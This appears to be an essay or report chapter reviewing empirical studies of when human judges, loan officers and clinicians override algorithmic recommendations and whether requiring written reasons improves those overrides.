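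A cap on the number of overrides works even when giving a reason takes no effort, as with drug alerts. But a doctor who had reached the cap would have to obey the next alert, however useless it was.

Budgets also make a person's treatment depend on timing. In the two-period example, a household that would gain 4 from an override does not get one in the first period, but an identical household gets one in the second if the caseworker still has her override. A court could hardly defend treating two defendants that way. If each override instead requires the same amount of writing, the reviewer has no reason to treat identical cases differently.

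Written reasons, unlike a count of overrides, can also help an institution improve its algorithm. Dawes and colleagues thought that experts should put their extra information into the model instead of using it to adjust the model's results case by case. Even an overall impression of an interviewee can become a variable, and the institution can then test whether it predicts anything. In one of the medical exceptions they discuss, doctors who had examined intensive-care patients made better predictions than a scoring system called APACHE-II, but a later version predicted survival better than doctors did.

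This works for facts that come up often, such as a borrower's savings or a patient's dialysis, but some decisive facts are too rare for a model to learn from. Glotz may break his leg once in a thousand Fridays, so someone will still need to override the table that week, however often statisticians update it.

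## Do human overrides make decisions better or worse?

Human overrides improve on an algorithm's decisions only if enough of them are correct, and that share is hard to measure because the data lack some outcomes. If an algorithm recommends releasing a defendant and the judge detains him, nobody finds out whether he would have returned to court. Similarly, a lender never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid.

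### Judging a decision without seeing the alternative

The simplest way to estimate how detained defendants would have behaved is to assume they would have behaved like released defendants with the same score. Suppose a judge sees 100 people with the same score, releases 80 and detains 20. If eight of the 80 miss court, or 10 percent, the assumption implies that two of the 20 would have missed it too. But the judge may have detained those 20 because they had talked about leaving the state. If 12 of them would have missed court, she chose well. The assumption rules out the possibility that researchers want to test, which is that judges have relevant information the score lacks.

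Overrides are also hard to evaluate because judges may weigh the same risk differently. A strict judge might agree with the algorithm that a defendant has a 10 percent chance of missing court and still detain him. In a report on New York City's judges, the UChicago Crime Lab (2024) therefore says a judge made a "systematic prediction mistake" only if the judge misjudged the risk of a group of defendants, given their recorded characteristics.

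Many courts assign cases to whichever judge is on duty, so different judges see similar defendants. Suppose one judge releases 80 percent of low-scoring defendants, and 12 percent of those she releases get into trouble. A second judge releases 90 percent, and 13 percent get into trouble. If this trend is linear, the rate would be 14 percent for a judge who released every low-scoring defendant, including those both judges would detain. This estimate is more reliable if some judges already release almost everyone with a low score.

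Researchers can also run experiments in which they show a judge an algorithm's advice in some cases and withhold it in others, or let only some lenders adjust a score. Comparing the results gives the average effect of the advice or discretion, but does not show which overrides were right.

### Bail judges in a mid-Atlantic city

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided between October 2016 and March 2020 in a large mid-Atlantic city. The city's tool, a points table, gives each defendant two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. It recommends detention for anyone who scores 6 for risk of a new arrest, about 16 percent of defendants. Judges could override its recommendation for any reason, and did so in 54 percent of the cases where it recommended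 detention and 12 percent of those where it recommended release.

The law there lets bail judges consider only whether a defendant will miss court or commit a new crime, which is also what the algorithm predicts. Judges usually decide before the hearing, from a written report that the researchers could read. The report contains facts the algorithm does not use, such as the defendant's address or a pretrial officer's note about mental illness.

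Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. For a judge who released 80 percent of defendants, they estimated how much misconduct there would have been if she had released the 80 percent with the lowest risk scores. A judge who is stricter than the algorithm but ranks defendants in the same order performs as well as the algorithm in this comparison.

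An estimated 90 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm. Misconduct among the people they released was 2.4 percentage points higher on average, an increase of about 15 percent. The other 10 percent of judges beat the algorithm. The published article by Angelova and colleagues (*Review of Economic Studies*, 2025) reports the same split.

An estimated 69 percent of judges did worse than they would have done by releasing the same number of people at random, though the true share could plausibly be as low as about 40 percent. The averages also suggest that judges did worse than random release. They released 83 percent of defendants, and 15.9 percent of those released missed court or were arrested again. The estimated rate would have been 14.7 percent if judges had released everyone, which implies that the people they detained were safer, on average, than the people they released. Releasing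 everyone would still have raised total misconduct from about 13 cases per 100 defendants to about 15, because more people would have been free.

The better judges overrode the algorithm at least as often as the weaker ones, at similar scores and for defendants with similar records, so the difference seems to lie in how they used private information. The weaker judges were more likely to detain people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, though these facts predicted little. They were also more likely to release people charged with violence against an adult or flagged by pretrial officers for an aggravating factor, both of which predicted misconduct.

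In a survey, the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race, while the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money. The better judges also used cash bail less often and conditions such as drug treatment more often.

Weaker judges also overreacted to shocking cases. After they handled the case of someone arrested for a homicide or another serious violent felony while on pretrial release, their release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over their next four shifts. The better judges' release rates hardly changed.

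A court that wanted to leave discretion only to its best judges would have trouble identifying them. Experience, gender, political party and legal training did not predict which judges performed well, though former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better-performing group. Performance did persist, with a correlation of 0.64 between a judge's results in the first and second halves of her cases, after adjusting for chance. But the estimates for individual judges are generally too imprecise to show how well each one performed.

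Angelova and colleagues got similar results when they counted only missed court dates, only violent arrests, or offenses weighted by their cost to society. These checks address the possibility that the judges were pursuing a goal the researchers had overlooked, such as preventing violence while tolerating missed court dates. The share of judges who did worse than the algorithm rose from 90 to 95 percent when the researchers used a more sophisticated machine learning model.

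### Evidence from other courts

An earlier bail study by Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) also found that judges treated high-risk defendants inconsistently. As Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe it, judges released people with a predicted risk of 75 percent almost as often as people with a predicted risk of 48 percent. They were too lenient with high-risk defendants facing minor charges and too harsh with low-risk defendants facing serious ones. In a simulation, following the researchers' algorithm could have cut crime by up to 24.7 percent, or jailing by up to 41.9 percent.

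Kleinberg and colleagues also trained a model to imitate the judges, and it did better than they did. The model kept the judges' general habits but not their case-by-case variation, so that variation must have done more harm than good overall. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) reports that a simple decision tree using a few facts can reproduce bail decisions accurately, so the individual detail that is supposed to justify overrides plays a smaller part in them than one might expect.

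A randomized trial in Wisconsin was more favorable to judges. It showed the judge recommendations from the Public Safety Assessment, the instrument New Jersey uses, in some cases and not in others. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, judges who saw a recommendation followed it 70 percent of the time but made about as many errors as judges who did not see one.

The Wisconsin tool was often harsher than the judges. In 20.7 percent of the cases where the judge saw no recommendation, the judge released the defendant on a signature alone but the tool would have required cash bail, according to *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024). The reverse happened in only about 9 percent of those cases. Used alone, the tool would have required cash bail unnecessarily more often than the judges did, so a rule that made judges follow it would have made decisions worse. A similar rule in the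 mid-Atlantic city would probably have made them better.

The evidence from sentencing is harder to interpret because judges are supposed to consider more than risk. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) studied Virginia's risk assessment tool for diverting drug and property offenders from prison. It found that judges responded to the scores but also departed from them in systematic ways, with no detectable gain in public safety or reduction in incarceration. In their simulations, judges who strictly followed the tool would have sent fewer people to prison but given young people longer sentences.

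Virginia's tool was also a weak predictor. When only one of two offenders was later convicted of another felony, the tool had given that offender the higher score about 58 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a coin flip. Stevenson and Doleac's *Online Appendix* (2023) reports that a more complex model with more data reached only 59 percent. The offenders were all fairly similar, so any formula had little information to distinguish them. A judge who ignored these scores gave up much less information than a lender who ignores an accurate credit score.

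Another way to test overrides is to compare judges who override often with judges who rarely do. *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* (Anwar, Engberg and colleagues, 2024), a study from the research organization RAND, makes this comparison. When the tool recommended release, 15 percent of judges agreed less than 40 percent of the time, while 22 percent agreed more than 70 percent of the time. The second group released more than three times as many defendants as the first, yet the defendants assigned to it were no more likely to reoffend.

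That result is strong evidence against the harsh overrides in those courts. The researchers measured reoffending among everyone assigned to a judge, including people the judge detained, so detaining more people should have lowered the rate if the judges had picked dangerous ones. The comparison did not cover lenient overrides, so the result is not evidence for or against them.

### Racial disparities in overrides

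Even when an algorithm makes similar recommendations for different racial groups, the results can be unequal if people override it more often for some groups than for others. New York City's pretrial tool estimates whether a defendant will return to court. Goh, Rempel and Weill (2025), in *Alignment with New York City’s Pretrial Release Assessment*, examined 251,917 decisions from 2021 to 2023. The tool recommended release without conditions for 87 percent of Black, 88 percent of Hispanic and 85 percent of white defendants.

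Judges followed those recommendations in 83 percent of misdemeanor cases but only 30 percent of violent felony cases. The racial gap in violent felony cases was large.

| Violent felony defendants recommended for release | Released without conditions | Bail or detention |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 26% | 44% |
| Hispanic | 32% | 39% |
| White | 43% | 29% |

Some of the gap reflects other differences between defendants. Black defendants were 17 percentage points less likely than white defendants to be released without conditions, and 9 points less likely after Goh and colleagues controlled for factors such as criminal history and housing. The researchers argue that judges gave too much weight to old convictions and unstable housing, which the tool had already counted.

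The New York figures do not show that every departure was a mistake. Judges may have known things that the data do not record, and state law requires them to consider some factors that the tool leaves out. Goh and colleagues also could not tell whether judges looked at the recommendations. But state law does not let judges set bail because they think a defendant is dangerous, and a violent charge does not predict that a defendant will miss court, so it is hard to explain why judges rejected so many of the recommendations in violent cases, whatever the defendant's race.

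How often judges followed release recommendations also varied by the borough of arrest. For nonviolent felonies, they followed 72 percent in the Bronx, compared with 39 to 43 percent in Manhattan, Queens and Staten Island.

In Virginia, Black defendants received sentences about 12 percent longer than other defendants with the same risk score, even after Stevenson and Doleac accounted for the recommended sentence and the judge. Kentucky gave judges a recommended default for bail based on risk scores, and Albright (2024) found that a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 50 percent in marginal cases. But Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) report in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* that judges set harsher conditions than the default more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones. A lenient default can therefore help defendants overall while widening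 the gap between groups.

Following the algorithm more often seems to narrow racial disparities in detention. Anwar and colleagues found smaller disparities among judges who agreed with the tool more. But overrides do not always make disparities worse. In the mid-Atlantic city, about a third of judges treated white and nonwhite defendants of equal risk more equally than the algorithm would have, and the judges who predicted misconduct better also tended to be fairer.

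### Loan officers and lending models

Lending offers some of the best evidence that discretion can improve decisions, though mostly where the model has little data. *Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) reports an experiment with 428 companies that sell goods to other businesses on credit. All used a platform that scores customers and recommends a credit limit for each. A randomly chosen half also received a slider that let them move the limit up or down to reflect their own knowledge.

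Companies with the slider departed further from the model, and the customers to whom they shifted credit paid more reliably. The improvement came entirely from private firms with no public financial statements or social media accounts. For other borrowers, the slider made no detectable difference to risk. For customers that several companies were competing to supply, it increased risk but also brought in more orders. Companies may have accepted more late payments to win the business.

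The models have since improved and now draw on far more data. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) studies a Chinese company that lends to small businesses. From 2021 to mid-2023, its AI system decided every application alone. Then a cap on interest rates stopped the company from charging risky borrowers more, and the system rejected so many applicants that the business could not grow. So the company hired loan officers to make the final decisions.

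The system uses more than 20,000 variables to recommend whether to lend, how much, at what rate and for how long. A loan officer reads its report, talks to the applicant online for about half an hour, and decides. Of the loans that officers approved in 2024, 61 percent were ones the system had recommended rejecting, which American banks would call low-side overrides.

Chen and colleagues estimated the profit on each loan under the officer's terms and under the system's. The officers' terms were more profitable in 52 percent of cases, but their average profit was lower by about 0.5 percent of the amount lent, because their shortfalls were on average somewhat larger than their gains.

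Loan officers added more value when they recorded details such as a borrower's supply chain, family support or the story behind a lawsuit. They added less when they knew the borrower personally, when they had approved fewer loans than their colleagues, and late on Fridays, when they may have been trying to meet a weekly target. Complicated applications and fatigue also hurt their decisions, and explained more of the variation than the other factors did.

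In July 2024 the company began to consider defaults explicitly when evaluating loan officers. After that, the officers' use of borrowers' details helped more and personal connections did less damage, but fatigue and complexity did more damage. An institution can therefore change the quality of overrides without changing who may make them or on what grounds.

The study covers only approved loans, so it cannot show whether officers wrongly rejected applicants the system would have accepted. It was also not an experiment, because the change to AI-only lending and back happened for business reasons.

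Another field experiment suggests that how an employer presents the advice matters. Tian Lu of Arizona State University found that loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when the lender encouraged them to question an AI's recommendations instead of accepting them automatically, according to ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026). Such encouragement doesn't change what officers are allowed to do, but it is the opposite of Orange County's instruction to trust the instrument.

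In a randomized experiment with car loans, *Rise of the Machines* found that algorithmic underwriting produced 10.2 percent higher profits and 6.8 percent lower default rates than human underwriting. The two performed about equally on simple, low-risk loans, but humans did worse on risky and complicated ones, which lenders often reserve for human review. However, the experiment did not test human overrides of the algorithm.

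### Drug alerts and medical advice

Hospitals can check some overrides more directly than courts can, because the patient's chart shows what the doctor knew. In Nanji and colleagues' outpatient study of drug alerts, reviewers examined a sample of the overrides and judged about half of them appropriate. The share was 92 percent for allergy alerts but only 12 percent for alerts about patients with poor kidney function. In the later inpatient study, reviewers judged about 60 percent appropriate.

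These averages hide differences between types of alert. Doctors are nearly always right to dismiss allergy alerts but usually wrong to dismiss kidney alerts. Making them justify each dismissed allergy alert would mostly waste their time, while a stricter limit on dismissing kidney alerts might prevent harm. A hospital that applies the same override rule to both will be too strict with allergy alerts or too lax with kidney alerts.

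Reviewers' opinions of overrides seem to track harm, though they don't measure outcomes directly. In a 2018 study of intensive care patients, Wong and colleagues examined 2,448 overridden alerts and judged 82 percent of the overrides appropriate. Actual or potential harm from a drug followed about 17 of every 100 inappropriate overrides and 3 of every 100 appropriate ones.

Evidence on doctors who depart from treatment guidelines is mixed. Abaluck and colleagues, cited by Angelova and colleagues, studied patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes. They found that differences in how much patients stood to benefit did not justify most departures, and that many doctors chose no better than at random. But Finkelstein and colleagues found that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less than other people do. Doctors presumably want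 good care for themselves and their families, so some of these departures may reflect expertise.

An AI's diagnostic advice can be better than the doctor's own judgment, which makes overriding it riskier. In a 2024 trial led by Ethan Goh of Stanford, 50 physicians worked through written cases, and half of the physicians could use the language model GPT-4. Those with GPT-4 scored 76 percent and those without it 74 percent, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. The physicians who had the model evidently failed to use much of what it could offer.

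GPT-4's advantage in the trial was on written summaries, where someone had already selected the relevant facts. A doctor at the bedside has to find those facts and may notice some that are never entered into the computer. GPT-4 is now several generations old, however, and rejecting a stronger model's advice improves decisions only if doctors have better reasons for doing so.

In a 2025 study with real patients, Korom and colleagues tested a tool based on a later OpenAI model in 15 clinics in Nairobi. The tool reviewed clinicians' notes during the visit and warned them of possible mistakes, but they were free to ignore the warnings. Across almost 40,000 visits, independent physicians found that clinicians with the tool made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors than those without it. OpenAI took part in the study. The results show that people can benefit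 from good advice they don't have to follow, but not how often clinicians were right to ignore a warning.

Information that only the expert has can matter even when the expert gets strong advice. In an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, an algorithm's predictions did not improve radiologists' decisions on average unless the radiologists also had contextual information about the patient.

### Child-welfare workers and faulty scores

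The best-known evidence in favor of overriding comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. When someone calls the county's hotline to report suspected child abuse or neglect, a statistical tool gives the report a risk score, and a worker decides whether the county should investigate. For some time a technical fault gave the tool wrong information about some families, so workers saw scores that were too high or too low.

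De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied these errors in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) by calculating the correct scores and comparing them with the ones workers saw. Workers were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, although nobody had told them which scores were faulty. This was true even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override the tool.

This is good evidence that the workers had useful information. They could listen to the caller and look up the family's history, and what they learned might conflict with a score based on incorrect records. The same result is weaker evidence that their overrides improved decisions overall. The reviewer in the earlier 1,000-case example also overrode the algorithm more often when it was wrong, yet she made decisions worse overall. Workers help most when an algorithm malfunctions, because they then have many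 errors to catch.

Cheng and colleagues later compared workers' decisions in the same county with those the tool would have made alone, according to Lee and colleagues. The gap between the shares of Black and white children whose cases went forward would have been 20 percent under the tool, but the workers' judgment reduced it to 9 percent. This is the opposite of the pattern in New York and Kentucky. But a smaller gap does not by itself show that workers chose the right children in either group.

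### Comparing the fields

| Study | How it measured decisions | Effect of human discretion | What the measure leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angelova and colleagues | Missed court dates and new arrests | Harmful for about 90% of judges | Little that the law allowed judges to consider |
| Stevenson and Doleac | New felony convictions and incarceration | Departures limited the tool's effect | Punishment and mercy |
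| Anwar and colleagues | Reoffending and detention | Harsh departures brought no gain in safety | Any purpose besides safety and liberty |
| Costello and colleagues | Late payment and credit risk | Helpful for firms with little public data | Future sales, which they measured separately |
| Chen and colleagues | Profit on approved loans | Slightly harmful on average | Refused applicants and benefits to borrowers |
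| Nanji and colleagues | Reviewers' opinion of each override | About half to 60% appropriate | Actual harm to patients |

Overrides work better in some fields than in others, partly because the defaults differ in quality. Most drug alerts are false alarms, so doctors who dismiss them are usually right. The bail tool in the mid-Atlantic city was right more often than the judges who overrode it, whose hearings typically lasted less than five minutes. The Chinese loan officers had half an hour with each applicant and nearly matched a much more elaborate system. These results don't support a single estimate of how good human overrides are.

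The measures also differ in how fair they are to the person who overrides. Bail decisions in the mid-Atlantic city are the fairest test, because the law gave judges almost the same goal as the algorithm. In Virginia, people under the tool's age cutoff received sentences about 23 percent shorter than older offenders with the same risk score. A judge may reasonably think that a 20-year-old deserves less punishment than a 40-year-old for the same theft, but a researcher who counts only new crimes would see the shorter sentences as mistakes, since young people reoffend more. No similar reason justifies the longer sentences for Black defendants in the same data.

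In selective college admissions, no single outcome would prove a decision right. In an experiment with 19,545 applications at a selective American university, Lee and colleagues built two equally accurate models that ranked more than 70 percent of applicants differently, then randomly chose which model's score the admissions officers saw. A better score did not meaningfully raise an applicant's chance of admission. The officers protected applicants from arbitrary differences between the models, but the result would have been the same if they had ignored the scores.

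A judge's other aims do not always justify an override. Esthappan (2024), in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, interviewed 27 judges in four large American criminal courts and found that they cited risk scores selectively to justify harsher conditions. The judges were trying to meet their legal duties to protect the public and impose the least restrictive conditions, but also to get through heavy caseloads and withstand public scrutiny. A researcher who treated all of these aims as legitimate would excuse a judge who detained a low-risk defendant to avoid criticism in the press.

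## Does having to give reasons change which overrides are made?

A reasons requirement could reduce the number of overrides, because each one takes more effort or attracts more notice. It could also help people choose better overrides, by making them examine a hunch before acting on it. Or people could make the same overrides and learn to word their reasons better.

Most studies only count overrides, which is enough to detect whether requiring reasons reduces their number. To find out whether people choose their overrides better, researchers also need to know how many of the remaining overrides were right and how many of the abandoned ones would have been. To detect better excuses, they need to compare the stated reasons with what actually drove the decisions.

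### Kentucky's reasons by telephone

In June 2011 a Kentucky law, House Bill 463, made release without money bail the default for defendants whom the state's checklist rated low risk (0 to 5 points) or moderate risk (6 to 13 points), but not high risk (14 to 24 points). A judge who wanted to require money bail from a low- or moderate-risk defendant had to give a reason.

Accounts differ on what this duty required. *Requiring Written Bail Determinations* (Smith, 2026) describes a requirement to document in writing a finding that the defendant was dangerous or likely to flee. According to *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025), a few words to the court officer on the phone were enough. Judges usually decided within a day of the arrest, in a call lasting a few minutes. In 2015, *Kentucky's Protracted Struggle to Get Rid of Bail* (The Marshall Project, 2015) reported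 that some judges were still writing or saying only "flight risk" or "danger".

The duty to give reasons did not stop most overrides. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) calculated that the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had always followed the recommendation. It actually rose by four points, from 63 to 67 percent, and within a couple of years it was lower than before the reform. The median judge granted release without money bail to 37 percent of these defendants. Some judges granted it to more than 70 percent and others to almost none, although all had the same duty.

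Stevenson's longer study of the reform, *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), found that judges considerably changed how they set bail at first, but gradually returned to their old habits. Even the early change had little effect on who stayed in jail, perhaps because many defendants would have paid the bail that judges stopped requiring. Missed court dates and pretrial crime rose along with releases. Both would be expected to rise when more people are free, so we can't tell from these increases whether judges were choosing their overrides better or worse.

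"Flight risk" is a poor reason because it is only the legal ground for demanding bail. It leaves out what the judge knew about the defendant that the checklist missed, so nobody can check it. Albright found a racial gap in Kentucky's overrides even among defendants with the same score. Such reasons could not explain that gap, because a supervisor would have seen the same two words in Black and white defendants' files.

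### Protection from blame

Albright offers an explanation for why the recommendation changed any decisions at all. In Albright's model, a judge weighs the blame she will get if she releases a defendant who then commits a crime or misses court against the cost, as she sees it, of keeping someone in jail. She demands money bail if

chance of misconduct × blame > chance of detention × cost of detention.

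Suppose a defendant has a 20 percent chance of misconduct if released, and money bail would keep him in jail half the time. If the judge gives detention a weight of 1 and blame a weight of 4, the expected blame from release (0.2 × 4 = 0.8) outweighs the expected detention from bail (0.5 × 1 = 0.5), so she demands money. If the legislature recommends release, she can defend a release that goes wrong by saying she followed the law's advice, which might halve the weight of blame to 2. The expected blame then falls to 0.4, and she releases him even though her view of him has not changed.

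Kentucky was a good place to test this model because judges could already ask for the risk level before June 2011. A recommendation that only gave them information should have made little difference. But lenient decisions rose by 50 percent for low- and moderate-risk defendants, compared with high-risk defendants, for whom the law made no recommendation.

Some of that rise came from the new law making judges consider risk levels they had previously ignored. Albright estimated that judges had already been using the levels in about 80 percent of cases. After accounting for the remaining cases, Albright attributed an increase of 30 to 40 percent to the recommendation itself, in cases near the line between moderate and high risk. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for people with misdemeanor charges and no risk factors. Judges could have learned little about those defendants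 from the checklist.

The results fit the blame explanation but don't prove it. Some judges may have followed the recommendation out of respect for the legislature, or to avoid explaining themselves, since the law introduced the recommendation and the duty to give a reason together. But judges could give a reason in a few words on the phone, so the duty is unlikely to account for much of the change.

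If the blame explanation is right, a recommendation makes some overrides riskier for the judge than others. A judge who releases a defendant against a recommendation to detain takes all the blame if the defendant commits a crime, and in New Jersey the judge must also put the reasons for the override on record. A judge who detains a defendant against a recommendation to release runs less risk, because nobody will see what the defendant would have done if released.

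Who holds judges accountable also matters. Kentucky's trial judges are elected, and Stevenson and Doleac argue that voters punish judges for a release that goes wrong but may not notice a needless detention. They contrast Kentucky with New Jersey, where governors who supported bail reform appointed the judges and the jail population fell sharply. New Jersey changed much else at the same time, so the contrast is only suggestive.

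### Justifying an antibiotic

The best evidence that requiring reasons can reduce departures comes from a trial of antibiotic prescribing. Antibiotics do nothing for colds, influenza and most bronchitis, but doctors often prescribe them anyway. Meeker and colleagues (2016) tested three ways of discouraging this with 248 clinicians in 47 primary care practices in Boston and Los Angeles.

One of the three was accountable justification, in which the software displayed the guideline when a clinician ordered an antibiotic for a diagnosis that did not call for one, and asked for a reason in the clinician's own words. *How effective are social norms interventions in changing the clinical behaviours*, a review of such methods, reports that in the pilot study the reason went into the patient's record, where other clinicians could read it. If the clinician left the box empty, the note "No justification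 for prescribing antibiotics was given" was added to the record, but nothing was added if the clinician canceled the order.

The other two methods were a list of alternative treatments and a regular email telling clinicians whether they were among the best performers. The researchers randomly assigned whole practices to none, one, two or all three of the methods, according to the trial's protocol, *Use of behavioral economics and social psychology to improve treatment*. This let them estimate each method's effect separately.

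| Method | Inappropriate prescribing at the start | After 18 months | A year after the method ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.1% | 13.1% | 11.8% |
| Accountable justification | 23.2% | 5.2% | 10.2% |
| Comparison with peers | 19.9% | 3.7% | 6.3% |
| Suggested alternatives | 22.1% | 6.1% | 8.8% |

Prescribing fell by 18 percentage points where clinicians had to justify themselves and by 11 points in practices that used none of the methods. The justification prompt therefore reduced prescribing by about 7 points (plausible range 2.9 to 9.1), as the review *The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change* also reports. All the clinicians had taken a short course on the guidelines and knew that researchers were watching, which may explain much of the 11-point fall.

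The pilot is a reason not to credit the prompt with the whole fall. In *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing* (Persell and colleagues, 2016), the prescribing rate dropped from 24.7 to 5.2 percent in a year, but the researchers could not link the drop to any of the three methods. A hospital that had introduced the prompt everywhere and compared one year with the next would have concluded that the prompt was very effective.

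The last column of the table comes from a 2017 follow-up by Linder and colleagues, whose estimates are not exactly comparable with the earlier ones. In the year after the prompts stopped, inappropriate prescribing in the justification group returned most of the way to the level in untreated practices. It rose much less among clinicians who had received the emails. If writing reasons for 18 months had taught clinicians better judgment, they should have kept more of the improvement. They seem mainly to have wanted to avoid writing a justification, or having colleagues read it.

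An antibiotic prescription for a cold is nearly always a mistake, so a rule that discourages justified and unjustified overrides alike will still do more good than harm. The software also skipped the prompt for patients with certain chronic illnesses, who were most likely to be real exceptions. There was one small sign of harm. In practices that had both the justification prompt and the emails, about 1.4 percent of patients who went without antibiotics came back within a month with a possible bacterial infection, compared with 0.4 percent in practices with no intervention.

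A clinician could also avoid the prompt by recording a diagnosis that justified the drug, much as a bank analyst can adjust an applicant's income instead of overriding the score. But in the pilot, prescribing for all the respiratory diagnoses combined fell from 38.7 to 24.2 percent, which would not have happened if clinicians had only changed the diagnoses they recorded.

### When the software refuses the order

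A stronger limit has a bigger effect and does more harm when it is wrong. Strom and colleagues (2010) tested one with 1,981 clinicians at two Philadelphia hospitals. Combining warfarin with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole can cause dangerous bleeding. For half of the clinicians, the software blocked orders for this combination with a nearly hard stop, which left few ways around it.

Clinicians dropped the order after 57 percent of the blocking alerts, compared with 13.5 percent in the other group. But the trial ended early because the alert had delayed treatment for four patients who needed it immediately. Two were waiting for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a review of 69 studies, calls these delays clinically important.

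In the trial, a response counted as desirable if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes, even if the patient needed it. The blocking alert appeared 194 times and prevented about 85 more of the combinations than the usual system would have, or roughly 21 for each harmful delay. Whether preventing them justified the delays depends on how many of the 85 patients would have bled, which the trial did not measure. Many of them would probably have been safe with extra blood tests.

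The same review found that almost all the alerts it covered improved prescribing, and that most studies that looked at patients' health also found a benefit. In one exception, surgical infections rose after the introduction of an alert meant to shorten courses of preventive antibiotics in heart surgery.

Strom's group ran another trial that year with a weaker limit. When clinicians ordered warfarin with a common type of painkiller, some got an alert that they had to answer before continuing, and others got the software supplier's ordinary warning. Clinicians dropped the order after 25 percent of the alerts that required an answer and 28 percent of the ordinary warnings, so having to answer made no detectable difference. The antibiotic prompt also let clinicians continue, but it required them to write a sentence that their colleagues could read.

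The alerts in all these trials came from fixed rules, not an AI system. The guideline on colds is correct for almost every patient, whereas a model's advice may be right for one patient and wrong for the next. Requiring reasons for overriding a model could therefore do much more harm, even if it deterred the same number of overrides. The 2025 trial of an AI tool in Nairobi clinics did not test whether clinicians would have made better use of the tool's warnings if they had needed to explain ignoring them.

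### What psychologists know about accountability

People who expect to justify a decision do not always think harder about it. In a 1999 review of experiments, *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock concluded that accountability produces careful, self-critical thought only under fairly narrow conditions. People have to know, before they form an opinion, that they will need to explain it to an audience whose views they don't know. That audience should be well informed, interested in accuracy, and more concerned with how they reached the decision than with the decision itself.

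People who must justify a decision tend to agree with their audience if they know its views. An intake officer whose managers have told her to trust the instrument will probably override it less if she has to explain her overrides to them, whether or not those overrides would be right. People who learn that they must give reasons only after they have made a decision tend to defend it. A form that appears after a doctor has clicked "continue" encourages that kind of defense. A doctor who has seen the form many times expects it, but she also knows which answer will be accepted.

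Having to justify a judgment can even make it worse. Tetlock and Boettger (1989) asked people to predict students' grades from useful facts, such as hours of study, mixed with irrelevant ones. The irrelevant facts made predictions less extreme, and the effect was stronger among people who expected to justify their answers, apparently because they tried harder to use all the information they were given. A parole board member who must write an individual reason for departing from a score may likewise search the file for something distinctive and give it too much weight.

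In early experiments, people generally did better when held accountable for their process than for their results. But in a larger test, Chang and colleagues (2017) assigned more than a thousand people in a ten-month forecasting tournament to answer for their reasoning, their accuracy, both or neither. All the accountable groups forecast better than the group that answered for neither. Those who answered for accuracy did better than those who answered for their reasoning, and the gap widened over time. However, the people who answered for their reasoning wrote explanations that were more useful to others.

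A forecaster eventually learns whether she was right, and so does a lender that tracks its low-side overrides for two years. A bail judge learns this only about the people she releases, so holding her accountable for results would push her toward detention. Reviewing the reasoning may be the only fair way to hold people accountable for decisions like hers, even if it improves accuracy less than judging results would.

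Some researchers hope that a risk score can itself prompt judges to reflect. In *The Intuitive-Override Model*, DeMichele, Comfort and colleagues borrow the idea that judges start from a hunch and should deliberate to check it. "Override" in the title means a judge overruling her own intuition, not a computer. They interviewed judges in three places that use the Public Safety Assessment, but did not test whether the score or a duty to write reasons improved decisions.

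### Reasons that hide the cause

In an experiment by Spamann and Klöhn (2016), 32 American federal judges spent up to 55 minutes deciding a realistic appeal in a war crimes case. The researchers randomly varied whether a precedent favored the defendant and whether he was described sympathetically. The description affected the judges' decisions even though his personal qualities were legally irrelevant to the appeal, while the precedent had no detectable effect. The judges' written reasons discussed law and policy and did not mention his character.

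Every judge in the experiment wrote reasons, so it doesn't show whether the bias would have been worse without them. The size of the effect is also uncertain because there were so few judges. But anyone who relied on the written reasons would have misjudged what influenced the decisions.

Lawyers' reasons for rejecting jurors can be equally misleading. American prosecutors may not exclude a juror because of race, and if the defense objects, they must give another reason. Sommers and Norton (2007) had students and practicing lawyers play a prosecutor choosing which of two possible jurors to exclude. Both jurors' profiles were written to include a plausible reason for exclusion. Participants excluded the same person more often when his profile described him as Black, but when asked why, they rarely mentioned race and instead cited something else in the profile.

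In medicine, researchers can sometimes compare a recorded reason with what the doctor did next. Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013), in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, reviewed charts for nearly 500 drug-interaction alerts that primary care providers had overridden. They judged 68 percent of the overrides appropriate. In 121 of those, the provider's recorded reason was that he or she would monitor the patient as recommended, but the charts showed monitoring in only 43. In another 78 cases, providers reported that the patient had already taken the two drugs together, but the reviewers found no evidence of it.

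These providers may have meant to order the tests and forgotten, or may have known something about a patient's past treatment that wasn't in the chart. Some probably picked whichever code got them past the alert fastest. Whatever the cause, a hospital that totaled its reason codes would greatly overestimate how much monitoring took place. A false reason also makes a sensible override hard to learn from, because the hospital will look for the wrong flaw in its alert.

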